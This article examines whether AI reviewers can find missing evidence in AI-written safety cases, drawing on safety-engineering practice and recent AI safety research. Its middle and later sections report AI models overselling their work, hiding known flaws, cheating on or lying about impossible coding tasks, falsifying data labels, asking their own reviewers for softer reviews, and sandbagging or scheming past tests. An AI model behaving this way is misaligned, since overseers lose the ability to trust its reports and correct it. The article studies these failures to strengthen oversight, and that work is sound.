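# Can AI reviewers spot missing evidence in safety arguments written by AI?

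## What is a safety argument, and when is its evidence missing?

A safety argument is a chain of claims and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is the structured document that contains the argument and its evidence. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to AI models. (An assurance case is the same kind of document for any required property, such as security or reliability.) AI models can now write parts of these documents, and other AI models can check them. A premise is any claim that the conclusion relies on, and how useful the checks are depends on whether the reviewing model can tell premises the author has shown to be true from those the author has only asserted.

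### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) compared practice in British car making, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, and found that the history of safety cases was closely tied to well-known disasters. For instance, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led to a formal safety case requirement for the offshore industry.

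The safety case also suited Britain's move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Under the older approach, the regulator lists technical requirements for the operator to meet. In goal-based regulation, the regulator sets goals and the operator argues that it has met them. This gives the operator room to use new technology, but much of the regulator's job becomes reading arguments and deciding whether they hold.

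Safety cases came later to medical devices. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, that makers of infusion pumps submit their information as a safety case. These pumps push fluids such as drugs into a patient at a controlled rate, and the FDA had been receiving reports of software errors, failed alarms and pumps that delivered too much or too little fluid.

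The safety case for an air traffic control system may run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). But a long safety case does not guarantee a safe system. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, criticised safety cases produced as a box-ticking exercise. Sujan and colleagues cite his criticism and add that there is little evidence on how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

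Two papers did most to bring the idea to AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers divide an AI system into subsystems, such as a language model together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. Developers would argue first that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued for using safety cases in both companies' own decisions and government regulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, adopted them as a research agenda in 2024 and has published several partial examples.

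### Claims, steps and evidence

A safety case is usually structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Engineers have two well-known notations for drawing the tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from the early 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim (called a "goal"), a parallelogram describes the step of argument from lower claims to a higher one (a "strategy"), and a circle points to a piece of evidence (a "solution"). Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the same three parts under plainer names, and lets the author attach a "side warrant" to a step, stating why the lower claims are enough for the higher one. Before GSN, which originated at the University of York, engineers communicated safety arguments almost entirely in prose, according to the university's case study *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*.

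Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, an author who draws lines from a claim to two others beneath it in the tree asserts that the two, if true, are *sufficient* to establish the one above. An author who places evidence beneath a claim likewise asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish it. So a reviewer can doubt both the claims themselves and the steps between them.

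An invented example makes this easier to follow. Suppose a company wants to release a medical chatbot, and has an AI model write the safety case. The tree looks like this:

- **Top claim:** the chatbot does not give dangerous dosage advice.
  - **Claim 1:** the chatbot very rarely writes a dangerous answer. *Evidence:* on 2,000 test questions, an automatic grader found 3 dangerous answers.
  - **Claim 2:** the automatic grader is accurate. *Evidence:* a validation study, in which experts checked the grader's verdicts on another model's answers.
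  - **Claim 3:** a filter stops the remaining dangerous answers before a patient sees them. *Evidence:* none.

The test result is evidence that dangerous answers are rare. Three in 2,000 is a rate of 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 0.44%. But if patients send the chatbot 100,000 dosage questions a day, that rate would mean 150 dangerous answers a day, so the top claim depends heavily on the filter. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, and not for the company drawing them from the wrong place or the grader misreading the answers.

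### Four kinds of evidence gap

An evidence gap is any place where a safety argument lacks support it needs. The chatbot case has one gap of each kind.

| Kind of gap | What is wrong | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | A stated premise has no evidence or argument under it | The filter stops the remaining dangerous answers |
| Hidden premise | The argument needs something that the author never states | The test questions resemble what patients ask |
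| Insufficient evidence | The author cites evidence, but it does not establish the premise | The grader is accurate, because it did well on another model's answers |
| Omitted consideration | The author leaves out a hazard or a contrary finding altogether | Advice may get worse in long conversations |

Some of these gaps are much harder to find than others. SCSC recommends that reviewers work through an argument in stages, roughly from easiest to most demanding, and each gap comes up at a different stage.

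A reviewer finds bare claims early, when checking whether the argument is well formed. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can see that the filter claim has nothing beneath it, at least once the argument is in a diagram. SCSC suggests that software could do some of this checking.

To find a hidden premise, the reviewer has to reconstruct a step that the author skipped. For example, 3 dangerous answers in 2,000 is evidence about patients only if, among other things, patients write roughly the way the test questions do. The author never claimed this, so never had to defend it, and patients may not write that way. A test question might ask for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. A patient might write that their back is killing them and they've had four of the white ones since lunch, and ask if they can take two more.

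Insufficient evidence is hard to spot because the diagram looks complete: the claim has a circle under it, and the study cited in the circle exists. SCSC lists several questions for this stage, among them whether the evidence covers the whole claim, whether two pieces of evidence share a hidden flaw, and whether the evidence is relevant. As an example of a relevance problem, it gives a claim about a new version of some software that is supported by tests of the old version. The grader claim has the same defect. If the grader detects only one in five of *this* chatbot's dangerous answers, the 3 it found imply a total of about 15. A useful test is whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. The validation study fails this test because its results would be the same even if the grader performed very badly on this chatbot.

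Omitted considerations are the hardest gaps to spot. Suppose a patient mentions kidney disease in the first message to a chatbot and asks about ibuprofen forty messages later, when the chatbot no longer takes the disease into account. Nothing in the safety argument points a reviewer to this problem. SCSC counts the search for counter-evidence among the hardest parts of the work, because it has no natural end and because a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what is missing.

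The line between a hidden premise and an omitted consideration is not always sharp. One could restate the missing conversations as a hidden premise that single questions are a fair stand-in for conversations. The distinction is still useful because the two differ in where the reviewer has to look. A reviewer can find a hidden premise by carefully reading the step that relies on it, but an omitted consideration may have no connection to anything on the page.

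### Asserting a premise and demonstrating it

This structure does not make a claim true. SCSC says that GSN "simply provides a means of documenting an asserted argument." The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, likewise specifies which parts must exist and how they connect, but not how good their contents must be, so a case full of weak evidence could satisfy it.

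An author asserts a premise by stating it as true, and demonstrates it by showing the reader how it rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the premise were false. To demonstrate that a filter stops the remaining dangerous answers, the company could run several hundred dangerous answers through it and report how many got past. Until someone does that, the claim is still an assertion, however precisely the author describes the filter's design.

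An assertion is acceptable if the author labels it as one, but it causes trouble when it is presented as if it had been demonstrated. GSN has an oval for assumptions, which it defines as intentionally unsubstantiated statements, and a small hollow diamond for lines of argument that nobody has developed yet. If the chatbot case had an oval reading "the test questions resemble what patients ask", the premise would be no better supported, but every reader would know that the argument depended on it.

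Safety arguments are inductive, so even true premises make the conclusion only probable, and a determined critic can always find another way the conclusion could be wrong. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes and the stated use. For example, validation on another model's answers might be enough for a chatbot that recommends recipes.

A reviewer can record a doubt as a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. SCSC distinguishes two forms. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. If a hospital has logged a case in which the chatbot advised ten times the safe dose, that rebuts the top claim. An undercutting defeater accepts the premises but gives a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from them. SCSC's example is an argument that a driver doing 80 miles an hour must be breaking the speed limit, which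 fails if the road is private. "The company took its test questions from a pharmacology exam" would undercut the chatbot case in the same way, because the 3-in-2,000 result could still be true.

An argument can have a gap that nobody has noticed, but a defeater exists only once a critic writes it. Much of the work of review is turning gaps into defeaters that the author then has to answer. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe also has a strong incentive to notice supporting evidence and overlook problems. SRI, a research institute, therefore recommends defeaters as a guard against complacency and confirmation bias in its summary of Assurance 2.0, a development of the CAE approach. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case went through every element and listed defeaters.

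A safe system with a good safety case can still have a long list of defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of its own defeaters, some still open, and treats the open ones as places that need more evidence or argument. Many of them would defeat the case if it relied only on the AI being unable to cause harm, but they matter less because it relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards. How much a gap matters therefore depends on what else supports the conclusion. If the company had strong evidence for the filter, weak evidence about the grader would matter much less.

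### What safety engineers object to in AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In established industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. It records the hazards engineers identified, what they did to remove or reduce each one, how much risk remains and who accepted it. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing an existing model on the grounds that testing found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests on the finished engine being one step among many.

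They also find faults in how safety arguments are built. In one published CAE template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough, which invites hidden premises. They question the focus on catastrophe as well. Clymer and colleagues count harm as catastrophic at around billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known hazard, such as a model trained towards the wrong goal, only counts as a hazard once it reaches that threshold.

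AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers who don't import those industries' methods lose this justification. That seems too strong. Making authors write down their premises is useful for reasons unrelated to how nuclear engineers keep their hazard records. Feakins and colleagues also grant that the testing in this literature is rigorous and that some of the papers touch on earlier stages of development.

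The complaint about timing is harder to answer. Some AI safety researchers reply that safety engineering is a poor model anyway, because engineers mostly manage complicated systems, while an advanced AI might work against its overseers. But if a model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, a case built mainly on tests of the finished model is weaker, and evidence from development matters more. York researchers Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025) propose their own alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which keeps the older norms and applies them to the whole system, whether its AI is narrow or general-purpose.

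The dispute affects what a reviewer counts as missing. The chatbot case doesn't cover how the company trained the model to handle dosages, or what the company will do when a bad answer reaches a patient. A safety engineer from the nuclear industry would probably list these omissions first, while a reviewer whose only examples were AI safety cases from 2024 might not list either.

### How to score a reviewer

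An AI reviewer, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model used to check a text written by someone else. Given a case with 40 claims, it might list 6 as unsupported. Researchers hope such reviewers can contribute to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not fully check unaided. An inspector who reads ten pages an hour and has one eight-hour day can read 80 pages of a 500-page case, and must rely on someone or something else for the other 420. With very capable systems, more time may not be enough. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn that humans may be unable to judge a superhuman system's behaviour efficiently, and they propose debate between AI systems as a remedy.

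To test a reviewer, researchers need texts whose flaws they already know. One way to get them is to damage a copy of a sound argument, for instance by deleting the evidence for one claim. Researchers then use three measures to describe the result.

The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. A reviewer that flags 70 of 100 damaged cases and 20 of 100 undamaged cases has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. An item can be a whole document or a single claim. If the item is the document, rejecting the chatbot case because of its formatting counts as a detection, even though the reviewer has found none of the gaps.

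A reviewer's detection rate is informative only alongside its false-alarm rate. A reviewer that flags everything detects 100% of flawed cases but also raises a false alarm on 100% of sound ones. Suppose that a regulator receives 1,000 cases, of which 100 have a serious gap. A reviewer with a 70% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate flags 70 of the flawed cases and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Of its 250 flags, 28% are right, so a flagged case is almost three times as likely to be flawed as one picked at random. If the reviewer flags all 1,000 cases, only 10% of its flags are right, which is the same as the share of flawed cases overall, so human experts still have to read every case.

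The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates. In the example the ratio is 70 to 20, or 3.5, so a flag raises the odds that a case is flawed from 1:9 to 3.5:9, which is the same 28%. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a flag carries no information, whether the reviewer flags every case or flags 70% of them at random. This is a particular worry with safety arguments because it is always possible to think of one more reason why an inductive argument might fail, so a reviewer can object to every step of every case without saying anything strictly false.

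Both rates depend on where the reviewer draws the line between acceptable and not, and a reviewer that can tell better texts from worse ones may still set that line too high or too low. Paired discrimination avoids this problem. The researchers ask the reviewer to score a flawed text and its intact version, then calculate the share of pairs in which the flawed text scores lower, counting ties as half. If the flawed text scores lower in 30 of 50 pairs, ties in 10 and scores higher in 10, paired discrimination is (30 + 5) / 50, or 0.70. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average, and so does a reviewer that gives every text the same score, however harsh.

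Paired discrimination can overstate how well a reviewer spots missing evidence, though. Suppose a reviewer gives the intact chatbot case 9.0 out of 10 and the damaged one 8.9, and does the same for every other pair. Its paired discrimination is perfect, but if it approves everything above 7, its detection rate is zero. A regulator reading a real safety case has no intact version to compare it with.

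## Why might gaps be harder to see when an AI wrote the argument?

Researchers who damage a sound argument to test a reviewer choose its gaps, but when an AI model writes the argument, its training influences which gaps remain. Training on human approval tends to remove the ones humans notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make this point in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, as part of a wider case against relying on AI to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They argue that such research could persuade a company that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing it is trying to deceive anyone.

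AI companies have already handed some of this work to their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that their models contribute to their own development, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Given a description of an experiment and some supervision, a model can write the code, run it and plot the results. Anthropic has also built agents that try to design safety tests and investigate new models on their own.

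### How honest research could produce a false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with human researchers to study its successor, Agent N+1. They then use all of the research to estimate how likely the successor is to be safe, which is called an overall safety assessment. "Safe" here means only that the agent is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or a single expert's judgement. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, so one bad assessment can make all the later ones unreliable.

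The estimated risk of scheming must be both low and calibrated. If researchers assess many systems at a 1% risk of scheming, about 1 in 100 of them should turn out to be scheming. Producing such an estimate involves judgements that are hard to check.

Some research tasks have clear criteria for success, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs, and experts can agree on the result. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning nobody can fully specify what a good answer looks like. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Almost everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even though few people could define the criteria. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think an overall safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind.

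One task is judging what can be concluded from an indirect measurement. A company cannot test whether a possibly dangerous system would do serious harm by giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers instead run honesty tests, examine the system's internal activity or experiment on weaker models, and then decide how much they can conclude about the real system. The medical chatbot's 2,000 test questions raise a milder version of this problem, since the company could compare them with what patients write. The other task is combining many results whose errors may be linked.

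Sciences usually recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but if an overall safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

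Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also misjudge indirect evidence and share assumptions. But they claim that errors in AI-written research will probably be harder to find than errors in human research. They give five reasons: optimisation for approval, unfamiliar mistakes, the volume of research, arguments that humans can't follow and correlated work.

### Training that removes the visible mistakes

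Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that human judges like. This improves the work when the judges are reliable, but it also rewards mistakes that the judges systematically miss.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI author makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 100 of the 200, a detection rate of 50%. Training then removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. This leaves 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 9 of each, so their detection rate falls to 18%.

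In this example, the author makes half as many mistakes as before, and the number that get past the reviewers has dropped from 100 to 82. But the review has become much less informative. Someone who still believed that reviewers catch half of all mistakes would see the 18 they caught and infer a total of 36, when there are 100.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that continued training could make errors more convincing, which might increase the number that go undetected. This stronger claim depends on how much a model learns to appear correct rather than be correct. Human authors also learn to appear correct, from referees, managers and funders, but models may learn it to a much greater degree because approval shapes their behaviour far more directly than it shapes a scientist's.

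AI authors may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers tend to look for the kinds of error they know. For example, an AI testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py". If the other model can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, and its good behaviour becomes weak evidence that it isn't scheming. This mistake is trivial to fix once someone notices it, but a subtler version would be harder to notice. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from faint clues, so wording that looks ordinary to a person could also reveal the test to the model.

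Volume makes both problems worse. An inspector who can read 80 pages of a 500-page safety case can still read only 80 if an AI writes 5,000, and may feel pressure to skim. In the longer run, a solution for systems far more capable than people might rest on concepts that people can't follow, however much they read. This last reason is the most speculative of the five. Today's safety arguments describe ordinary experiments in ordinary language, and a patient expert could in principle find their gaps.

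### Ten results that share an assumption

The remaining reason is that the evidence may be correlated, meaning that if one result is misleading, others probably are too. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Together, the papers make scheming look unlikely if they are treated as independent, but all ten might rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave.

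Suppose each of ten results was certain to appear if the system is safe and had a 50% chance of appearing if it is not. Each result alone then favours safety by 2 to 1. If the ten are independent, together they favour it by 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, all ten results would appear even for an unsafe system. The probability of seeing all ten from an unsafe system is then:

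0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

The evidence now favours safety by 1 to 0.101, or only about 10 to 1. If the odds were even to begin with, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 9%, more than 90 times what it was before.

Ten more results of the same kind would hardly change this. Twenty independent results would favour safety by more than a million to one, but the ratio cannot exceed 10 to 1 while there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. Researchers would gain much more by testing the assumption. If they could cut that chance to 1%, the original ten results would favour safety by about 91 to 1.

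A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time is unlikely to see the problem. Once we allow for the shared assumption, each result on its own favours safety by about 1.8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, a difference hardly worth an objection. A reviewer who corrected every paper this way and then multiplied the ten figures would still get about 395 to 1. The large error comes from the multiplication, which treats the ten papers as independent. In a safety case, that assumption of independence would be a hidden premise in the step from the evidence to the claim it supports.

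Human researchers have this problem too, since whole fields share methods and biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI because many agents may be copies of one model, with the same training data and habits. An agent could select a few key papers to simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its choice. Engineers sometimes map dependencies between pieces of evidence with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one claim affects that of another. These may help when the dependencies are known. Existing oversight methods such as debate do not yet have a good way to recombine answers whose errors are linked.

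### How models describe their own work

So far this is mostly theory. Bowkis and colleagues' evidence on how current models behave includes the experience of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold their work on long, difficult tasks and played down or left out the problems.

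In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to set up some computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. In another case, AIs built a dataset of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but accidentally included the answer to an intermediate step in the question. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed a tidy sample and didn't mention any problems, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

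In a safety argument, these would be omitted considerations, the kind of gap reviewers usually find hardest to spot. Here, though, the AI author could identify the problem as soon as someone asked. Greenblatt thinks the cause was more likely training that rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on hard-to-grade tasks, and does not think they were carrying out a deliberate plan. Greenblatt told Transformer that such training "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work".

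Greenblatt also used separate copies of the models as reviewers. On fairly straightforward work, they gave a reasonable picture if they were instructed not to trust existing write-ups. On harder work, write-ups sometimes persuaded reviewers that the author had achieved more than it had, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. When an AI author wrote the instructions for its own reviewer, it sometimes asked for a much less critical review.

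Reviewers did better when Greenblatt named a particular type of cheating to look for, but this only helps with problems someone has already thought of.

This is one experienced user's account, with no counts of how often each failure occurred. Greenblatt says the tasks were harder and the agents more autonomous than in typical use. Greenblatt also put the chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year at about 70%, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree. Experts often disagree about many of the judgements in a safety argument.

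Bowkis and colleagues add two figures from system cards, the reports that companies publish about the capabilities and safety of new models. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing such a task in 29% of samples. Both figures are accurate but describe unusual conditions, since no model could have completed the tasks honestly. Opus 4.7's rate fell to 12.5% when it was told not to cheat. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

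Other comparisons between models point in different directions:

| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 45% | Opus 4.7: 45% |
| The same, after an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Opus 4.7: 12.5% |
| Lying about completing an impossible coding task | GPT-5.4: 7% | GPT-5.5: 29% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
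| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |

The newest models show the two largest improvements. Digital Applied (2026) reports Anthropic's figures on code summaries, and the figures on data labels come from Apollo's tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both are directly relevant to whether an AI author describes its work honestly, and they suggest that developers can greatly reduce overselling once they measure it.

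Apollo itself does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in the Astra results as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. This is because it had three days for testing, and in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, the model's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test.

AI models also still overstate their results. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples of low-severity misbehaviour. Its monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour of all kinds in 13.6% of about 54,000 simulated coding tasks with Astra, down from 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. "Low severity" is a fair description when a programmer can run the code and discover the problem, but in a safety case the same overclaim might be a premise. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's review of 886 sessions of internal use, describes a model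 that skipped checks requiring almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A claim such as "the automatic grader is accurate" could enter a safety case that way.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are fairly easy to catch for now. They are concerned about harder tasks, where no one can run the code or check the answer.

### Comparing human and AI-written assurance cases

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared human and AI authors more directly in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, using 46 assurance cases written by people and 217 by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They turned each case into a graph, with claims, arguments and evidence as points and the support between them as links. They measured how closely the AI-written cases matched the human ones and trained small neural networks to tell the two apart.

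They conclude that GPT-4o reproduced the content of human cases more reliably than the structure. In their two sources of AI-written cases, 99% and 75% of the human elements had a counterpart in the AI version. The links agreed much less well, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50. (F1 combines the share of the AI's links that were right with the share of the human links that it found, and 1 is perfect.)

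The content result is weaker than it looks, because the published matching rule pairs elements to maximise total similarity but sets no minimum similarity for a pair. An AI case with as many elements as the human one could therefore match all of them, however different the wording. The 99% comes from the source where AI cases were longer on average than human ones, and the 75% from the source where they were shorter. The figures may therefore mostly reflect length.

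The structural result has a different problem. The original AI-written cases listed elements without links, and Ikhwantri and Marijan prompted GPT-4o to infer the links afterwards. They acknowledge that their networks may have detected the effects of that prompt instead of the way GPT-4o argues.

The best networks identified the author correctly in 97% of the test cases, or 70 of 72. But 61 of the 72 were AI-written, so always answering "AI" would have scored 85%. It would also have achieved an F1 of 0.92, not far below the headline 0.94 in the paper's abstract. A network could also do well by recognising the layout, because 39 of the 46 human cases come from a single drone project and use a different layout from all the AI-written ones.

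An experiment more relevant to reviewers had the networks predict which elements of a human-written case were linked. One network ranked a real link above a false one about 80% of the time when trained on human-written cases, but only 64% of the time when trained only on AI-written ones. Guessing would get 50%. This suggests that a tool that learns to recognize support from one kind of author may do worse on the other, although here too the AI-written links were the ones GPT-4o had added later. The study did not count unsupported claims, so it doesn't show whether AI authors leave more evidence gaps than people do.

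### Making the author cite every step

AI authors have one clear advantage over human ones. A company can require a citation for every claim, and a model will supply them all, even if there are 400. Software can then reject any claim without a citation. In the chatbot case, this rule would immediately have flagged the uncited claim that a filter stops the remaining dangerous answers.

The author could satisfy the rule by testing the filter or by citing its design document, which describes what the filter should do but not how well it works. Citing the document leaves the claim with insufficient evidence instead of none, and that gap is harder to spot. If training rewards whatever passes review, and reviewers rarely open the citations, the author has little reason to test the filter.

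A citation rule also can't catch a premise the author never stated or a hazard the author left out. Nor does it stop good presentation from swaying the reviewer. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* tested this on scientific papers and found that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

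## What did human experts find missing in a real AI safety case?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, and six outside reviewers later spent three months looking for gaps in it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) links each of their doubts to the claim it challenges, which makes the review useful to compare with the work of AI reviewers.

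Phuong and colleagues, who wrote the case, argue that the model isn't able to do severe harm by scheming. This avoids the harder task of showing that the model has the right aims. The argument has two branches:

- **Top claim:** the model, as deployed, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".
  - **Branch 1:** to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. *Evidence:* published papers and DeepMind's own threat modelling.
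  - **Branch 2:** the model lacks at least one of the two. *Evidence:* five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing, seeking out and being able to use relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings. DeepMind sets the threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

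The safety argument is much stronger if harm requires both stealth and awareness, because DeepMind then only has to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two judgements are independent. The chance that the model lacks at least one is then 99%. But if either ability is enough for severe harm, the model must lack both, and the chance of that is only 81%.

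The reviewers think either ability could be enough on its own. A stealthy model with no awareness of its situation might find the information it needs in its prompt, and an aware model with no stealth might talk staff into relaxing their oversight. The two judgements also aren't independent, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear to lack both abilities.

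### How the reviewers worked

The team put in about four person-months, with each member working roughly one day a week. They came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Together they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the team started, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind.

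Each of the six first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its structure against the rules of Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the notation DeepMind had used. Two members each searched one branch for defeaters, element by element, and then criticised each other's work. The team also read the cited papers, traced ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the authors' confirmation bias.

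Many of the problems that the experts later worked out in detail were already in their pooled notes from the first reading. Members with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance found more of these problems at that stage. The team did not follow up a few other good early doubts. For example, someone noticed that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly able to do it.

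The final list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised. The structural check found an incomplete top claim, undefined terms, missing justifications for steps in the argument, and unanswered defeaters. DeepMind had also attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why it supported them.

The reviewers also thought the argument was clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for making the tests public. They found that DeepMind discussed possible defeaters of its own argument more openly than developers do in most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

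### One finding of each kind

The reviewers used their own categories, but their findings include all four kinds of evidence gap.

| Kind of gap | Finding | What it took to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | DeepMind asserts that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | The text alone |
| Hidden premise | The argument needs the deployed system to have no abilities beyond those of the model tested | The text, and knowledge of how companies deploy AI agents |
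| Insufficient evidence | The eleven awareness tests mostly repeat one test | Descriptions of the tests, and some experience of testing models |
| Omitted consideration | An employee could give the model too much access by mistake | Knowledge of how accidents happen in large organisations |

The unsupported claim would be easy to miss in the diagram because a label beneath it reads "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both in the paper and found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. Software that searched for claims with nothing beneath them would have missed the problem. A careful reader with no knowledge of AI could have caught it by checking the label against the text.

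The reviewers needed outside knowledge to argue that the claim is false. They cite two software failures that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code.

Both examples are weak because they were accidents, whereas DeepMind was thinking of employees who intend harm and would have to hide it. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, a saboteur with the right access might push through a similar update and call it a mistake. A third example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, fits better. In 2008 a trader at the French bank Société Générale concealed unauthorised trades that lost the bank about €4.9 billion.

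The hidden premise concerns DeepMind's tests, which mainly covered the model on its own. A deployed agent also has instructions, memory, tools and software that links its actions. The instructions may include details of the agent's surroundings that it could not have worked out itself, and steps that each look harmless may add up to something that no monitor flags. The reviewers outlined a plausible deployed system with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered one of them.

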